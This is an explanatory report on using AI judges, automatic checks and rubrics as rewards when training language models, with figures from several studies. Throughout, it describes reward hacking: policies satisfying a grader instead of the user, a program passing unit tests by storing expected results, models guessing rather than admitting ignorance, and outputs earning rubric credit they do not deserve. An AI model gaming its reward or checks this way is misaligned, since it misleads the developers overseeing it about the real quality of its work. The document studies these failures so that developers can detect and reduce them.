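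A policy can also learn to satisfy a judge without satisfying the user. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's recent model GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this doesn't match what he wants. This is one user's impression and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model, but developers should expect this behaviour if they optimise too hard against a judge.

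Some errors come from missing information. A judge given only the text of a conversation has to guess what the user hoped to get from it, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did little better than chance at predicting the preferences of the workers in Chang and colleagues' study.

### A test on research proposals

Judges have a harder task when the answer depends on expert opinion and nobody can check it quickly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

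Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. For the final test, the team kept only strong-confidence pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimated that other researchers would match the label 77% of the time.

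The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Almost all the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the range that guessing could produce. Those two were among the strongest models at general agentic work, so better general ability evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement of this kind.

Baig and colleagues identified several reasons for the low scores:

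- Swapping two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so position bias was still a problem in 2026.
- Models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the original question, although the instructions told them not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so this amounts to about three more correct choices.
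- When the researchers supplied examples of human preferences, the models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The examples helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Opus 5.

Fable 5's overall accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest. It was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs that combined proposals for different questions. If the 60% and 69% figures come from the same set-up, it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Its main weakness may therefore be one that a different prompt could reduce.

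The benchmark is too small to rank models reliably, since each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The human estimate is also uncertain because it usually combines scores from different people, as often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals. Agreement was 83% when the same researcher had scored both, but that was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or resources. The reader calculated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote relatively little and couldn't search the web.

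These limitations make 60% a poor estimate of what a well-equipped judge could do. But a developer who used these models unchanged to choose between research proposals would get labels with little connection to expert opinion. More labels wouldn't help much if the models kept overvaluing the same things.

The evidence supports replacing most, but not all, human labels on ordinary summaries and conversations, where a model's labels match a person's about as often as two people's labels match. People are still needed for some of the work. In Google's experiment, people judged the final models, and the researchers could choose a good prompt for the labelling model only by comparing its labels with human ones.

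### Sending the hard pairs to people

A developer who can afford a few thousand human labels should use them on the examples the judge is most likely to mislabel. This is called active selection. Xu and colleagues did it by looking for examples where the judge's labels conflicted with a reward model trained on those labels.

GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on the results. A reward model learns the patterns that most of its training labels follow and has trouble fitting exceptions. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the score of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Three hypothetical cases show what they did next:

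| Score difference | Likely meaning | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The label fits the general pattern | Keep the AI label |
| −0.5 | The pair is hard, or the label is wrong | Ask a person |
| −4 | The label strongly contradicts the pattern | Reverse it automatically |

The method sets the boundaries where the sorted differences begin to change sharply. The next reward model is trained on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, without the doubtful ones. Repeating this for several rounds directs people to different kinds of mistakes as the reward model improves.

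The researchers had to repeat each human label four times in the training data so that the far more numerous AI labels would not outweigh it. They also had to leave a wide margin around the doubtful region when deciding which AI labels to keep. Without both measures, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.8%, almost the same as using no human labels.

Restricting the work to a quarter of the data increased the benefit of each human label. Once the reward model had improved on that quarter, it labelled the whole dataset. People labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% for dialogue and from 78.8% to 88.0% for summaries. For dialogue, the gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs, and for summaries it was 5.3 times as large.

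The researchers then used the labels to train models with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model:

| Source of labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On dialogue, GPT-4o's labels alone brought no improvement, whereas Google's AI labels had worked as well as human ones. The two experiments used different judges, training methods and evaluators, so it isn't clear why the results differed. But a developer can't assume that AI labels will work just because they worked elsewhere.

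Training on selected human labels even worked better than training on a full set of them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their filtering, which removed some of the noise in the human data. The result is less surprising if many of the original labels were careless. However, Claude judged the outcome, and it may have favoured models trained on another AI's preferences.

The saving might be smaller in a real programme. Google's reward models trained on human labels reached only 72–76% accuracy on dialogue data from this source, compared with 89.6% here, so the labels that Xu and colleagues treated as correct were probably more consistent than ordinary raters' choices. Hard pairs also take longer to judge, but even if each cost three times as much as an average pair, labelling 6% of the data would cost 18% as much as labelling all of it.

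Weaker judges can still be useful in this arrangement. With GPT-4o mini's labels, the method started out 2.6 points worse on dialogue and 5.6 points worse on summaries, but these differences had almost disappeared once people had labelled 10% of the pairs.

Human labels can also improve the judge's instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, gave its AI labellers nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators. For each new pair, the prompt also included up to eight examples retrieved from a trusted "gold" set, so one human label could influence many AI labels. Google's eight fixed examples had made its judge worse on summaries, so a developer should test retrieved examples on held-out human labels before adopting them. For the most complex tasks, the Skywork team used models that could search the web.

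### Auditing a random sample

Active selection can miss some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge confidently prefers answers with a certain mistake, the reward model will learn the same preference and the pairs will look easy, so active selection won't send them to people. Xu and colleagues check for this by showing people a few of the most confident labels, but these cover fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, or fewer than 50 in a dataset of 50,000. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, even a sample of 50 would contain none of the wrong ones about 8% of the time.

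The developer therefore also needs people to label some randomly chosen pairs without seeing the judge's labels. If they disagree with the judge on 10% of 400 of these pairs, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 7% and 13%. The developer can't estimate this rate from the selected pairs, because it chose them for being difficult. People might reverse 45% of the judge's labels on those pairs even if the judge was right about nearly everything else.

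A judge may disagree with one person and still be right. If two people label every audited pair, the developer can compare how often the judge agrees with each of them and how often they agree with each other. For *Aligning Agents via Planning*, two annotators independently labelled a sample from each type of task. Agreement was high on 51 pairs about refusing unsafe requests (Cohen's kappa of 0.86), but a judge that handles refusals well may still be poor at comparing two plans for a complicated journey. An overall average could hide this if refusals made up most of the sample.

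The audit also has to continue as training progresses. A policy that learns to exploit a weakness in the judge will do so in more and more of its answers, so a sample from the first week can't show how reliable the judge is in the tenth. The same few hundred pairs are still useful as a fixed test when the developer replaces the judge with a newer model, because the answers stay the same and any change in agreement comes from the judge.

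## Replacing comparisons with written criteria and automatic checks

A person or model comparing two answers has to decide each time what makes one better. For some tasks, the developer can decide this in advance. A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem if the correct answer is known. For tasks with no single right answer, someone can list what a good answer should contain, and a model can check the answer against each item.

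### Rewards that a program can compute

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developers kept the usual drift penalty but replaced the reward model with a function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Half of their 29,946 prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that software can test, such as a word limit.

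The gains were modest and mostly limited to what the checks covered, since even an accurate check may reward only part of what the developer wants. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 81.1% to 82.4% on a test of following constraints. Its average over 12 benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and its safety score fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. Some training runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse elsewhere.

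*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a much larger gain. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples would limit how the model learned to reason. The model, R1-Zero, earned an accuracy reward if its final answer was right or its program passed a set of tests, and a format reward if it put its reasoning between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer as it learned to check and revise its work, although DeepSeek didn't directly reward it for doing so.

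### One update from a group of answers

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLVR as the dominant way to train reasoning models and GRPO as its standard algorithm. The policy writes a group of answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward r. The training signal for an answer, called its advantage, is

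A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers, two of them correct, and a correct answer earns 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

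If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time. With 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, it will fail them all 44% of the time. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves. The developer therefore needs a supply of problems that the model solves only sometimes, and they have to get harder as the model improves.

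### Combining checks with other rewards

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. Another DeepSeek model judged the preference pairs for helpfulness. DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, R1's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%.

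Developers now also apply automatic checks to longer work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes how developers train research and coding agents on whole multi-step tasks. Cursor's simulated coding sessions are one example.

A check on the final result doesn't assess the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites researchers who add criteria that penalise unsound steps in mathematics. But when each step is graded, a model can learn to write incorrect steps that look correct to the grader. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as one reason why DeepSeek rewarded only outcomes.

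### Criteria for work without one right answer

In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke (quoted in Willison, 2024). A rubric, or written list of criteria, partly solves this problem by breaking a vague judgement into smaller questions that a grader can answer more consistently, although the reward is still not objective.

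OpenAI tried this for refusals. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned a safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or judgemental language. A grader model estimated the probability φ that each statement was true. The researchers added a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

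total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Software fitted the weights w to ranked examples in a couple of minutes on a laptop. For a request the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal had to score higher than a judgemental one, and both had to score higher than a harmful answer. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
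|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, though human labels gave the safest model. The evidence on safety is limited because only 70 of the test prompts called for a refusal. Grader quality also mattered a lot. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%.

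Rules are also easier to correct than labels, because a developer can fix a rule by rewriting a sentence but may have to pay for new labels. The first model trained on the human safety labels refused every safe request in the test because the data contained too few refusals with low ratings, and the researchers had to repair the dataset. In another experiment, some raters favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

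### A separate rubric for each request

OpenAI's rules applied to whole classes of request, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a different rubric for every question. The team, at Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. A language model turned each reference answer into a rubric of seven or eight criteria on average and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, the reward was the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria.

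One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours to treat severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting acidosis too quickly can cause harm. The table applies the researchers' weights to two hypothetical answers. The first briefly recommends 150 mEq and explains why. The second works through the formula in detail and recommends the full 780.

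| Criterion | Weight | Brief, safe answer | Detailed, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why to start with a partial dose | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then gives the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Only the calculation |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Interprets the test results | 0.3 | No | Yes |
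| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| **Reward with a strict grader** | **5.3** | **2.6/5.3 = 49%** | **2.0/5.3 = 38%** |

The safe answer scores higher if the grader is strict, but if the grader accepts the calculation alone as meeting the fourth criterion, the dangerous answer gets 2.7 out of 5.3, or 51%, and training favours it.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall. They used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They then tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

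| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Grader's score, without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

On HealthBench, the best rubrics scored 12 points higher than the simplest method, but using the reference answer alone produced 7.8 points of that gain. HealthBench is itself scored with rubrics, so it may favour a model trained to satisfy checklists. Gunjal and colleagues found a smaller gain, of up to 7% in relative terms, on multiple-choice science questions, where covering extra checklist items doesn't help.

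### Tests that wrong answers pass

Unit tests can pass a faulty program if they cover too few cases, as they did when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two simple tests per problem. GRPO can make this worse on hard problems. Suppose none of eight programs solves a problem, but one passes the tests by returning expected results stored in its code. As the only program to pass, it gets an advantage of 2.65, more than either of the two genuine successes in the earlier example.

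A check can also rely on bad data. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that if a developer checks an agent's answers against an old copy of the web, the agent can earn a reward for confidently reporting an outdated fact. Developers who release research agents typically publish the model and training data but not a reward that others can run, so outsiders can't look for such faults.

A right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so the model does better by always guessing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several side effects of this kind of training, including that models admit ignorance less often, express confidence that doesn't match their accuracy, and follow instructions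 less faithfully. A developer could subtract 1 for a wrong answer, so that guessing would raise the average reward only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right.

### Graders that accept half an answer

Rubrics depend on a model to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, measured how often a policy learns to exploit that model's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

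Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met. They counted those that all three other models rejected, giving more weight to more important criteria.

| Training grader | Wrong credit, medicine | Wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

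By the end of training with the weaker grader, about two-thirds of the medical model's apparent new successes were false. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it gave the developer no reason to stop. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 errors into three groups. In 36%, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that included the bicarbonate calculation but not the lower dose. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't say. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

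Splitting compound criteria should prevent some of these errors. If the calculation and the lower dose were separate items worth 0.35 each, the dangerous answer would earn 44% and the safe one 56%, and a lenient grader would have no half-met criterion to accept.

The researchers also found a way to detect when learning has stopped without paying for better graders. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write answers. For each answer y, they then calculated

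log π(y | question) − log π(y | question, rubric),

averaged over the tokens. This is usually negative, and it approaches 0 as the policy becomes able to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Within each training run, it had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the three stronger models. It also peaked within 100 steps of those scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop.

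### Qualities that nobody wrote down

A better grader can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained under the stronger grader. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers to 85.8% of the prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original's answers to 78.4% when they didn't.

| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Change after training |
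|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote much longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. AI judges often favour longer answers, so that bias can't easily explain why they preferred the original.

The rubrics probably contributed. A doctor can list the facts an answer needs but can't anticipate every false or irrelevant thing it might add. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something carried only 8.6%. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down slightly from 51.6%.

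Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with more weight on the second kind of criterion, so they can't be sure the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each version only once. Their rubrics came from an automated system, and people might have written better ones. However, 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's human-written rubrics also rewards including something. Asking a model for more pitfalls may not be enough. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the model-written pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%, perhaps because the model was poor at predicting which mistakes would matter.

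### Changing the rubric or how it is used

One remedy is to stop easy criteria from making up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets all the criteria in the group. In the bicarbonate example, the developer could group the formula, the dose and the calculation, which together are worth 2.7. Even with a lenient grader, neither answer would earn any of that 2.7, so the safe one would score 30% and the dangerous one 19%. However, grouping makes the reward less informative, because an answer that meets two of the three criteria scores no better than one that meets none.

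The developer can also change the rubric before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so that the policy can't keep optimising against the same list. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the policy's errors guide changes to the criteria and their weights, while the original requirements stay in place. *Open Rubric System* (2026) returns to comparing pairs of answers, but with written principles to guide the judge.

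None of these methods guarantees that the rubric covers everything users care about. A developer should therefore also have people or strong models compare some answers without the rubric, and keep those judgements out of the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, only the comparison without the rubric showed that the model with the better rubric scores was worse overall.

### What happens to the paid work

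With rubrics, paid workers describe good answers instead of judging existing ones. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data for a March 2026 feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, joined a Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote sample requests and ideal answers. They then wrote a "detailed checklist of criteria" for each answer, according to Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*. A Chinese translation of the feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), adds that each task took several hours and that other workers reviewed the results.

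A developer can grade any number of answers with one rubric, so the human time saved depends on how many answers they grade. Suppose a rubric for one question takes five hours to write. If the question comes up five times during training and the policy generates 16 answers each time, the developer grades 80 answers with the rubric, which works out to 3.75 minutes of human work per answer. A rater who compares two answers in five minutes spends 2.5 minutes on each. If the developer uses the rubric for 1,000 answers, the human work falls to 18 seconds per answer.

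Comparisons can be reused too, because a reward model trained on them can score new answers, including answers to other questions. A rubric usually works for only one question, but it can stay useful when the model changes, because the correct dose of bicarbonate, for example, doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. By contrast, the reward model for Meta's character chatbots became much less accurate within a month.

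Writing every rubric by hand would still take a lot of time. At five hours each, rubrics for the 12,519 medical training questions that Mahmoud and colleagues used would take about 62,600 hours, nearly as long as the hypothetical specialist batch of 50,000 comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that experts could save time by writing only the ideal answer and having a model turn it into criteria. The model's rubrics worked as well as the doctors' when it had a reference answer, but noticeably worse when it didn't.

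Automatic checks save more labour, since a program can grade millions of answers for almost nothing. People may still have to write the problems, find the correct answers and make sure the tests cover enough cases. A mistake in a comparison affects one training example, while a mistake in a test or rubric affects every answer it grades, so tests and rubrics take more skill to write and need more careful review. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advertisement for people to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials, offers $50–60 an hour even for generalists. Applicants should have postgraduate study or two to three years of relevant experience.

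The work also gets harder as models improve, because developers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks that their models can't yet do. On a later project, Katya had to find requests that the model couldn't handle and also write the criteria, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Another worker's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her work and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her request so that they couldn't answer it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded AI-written.
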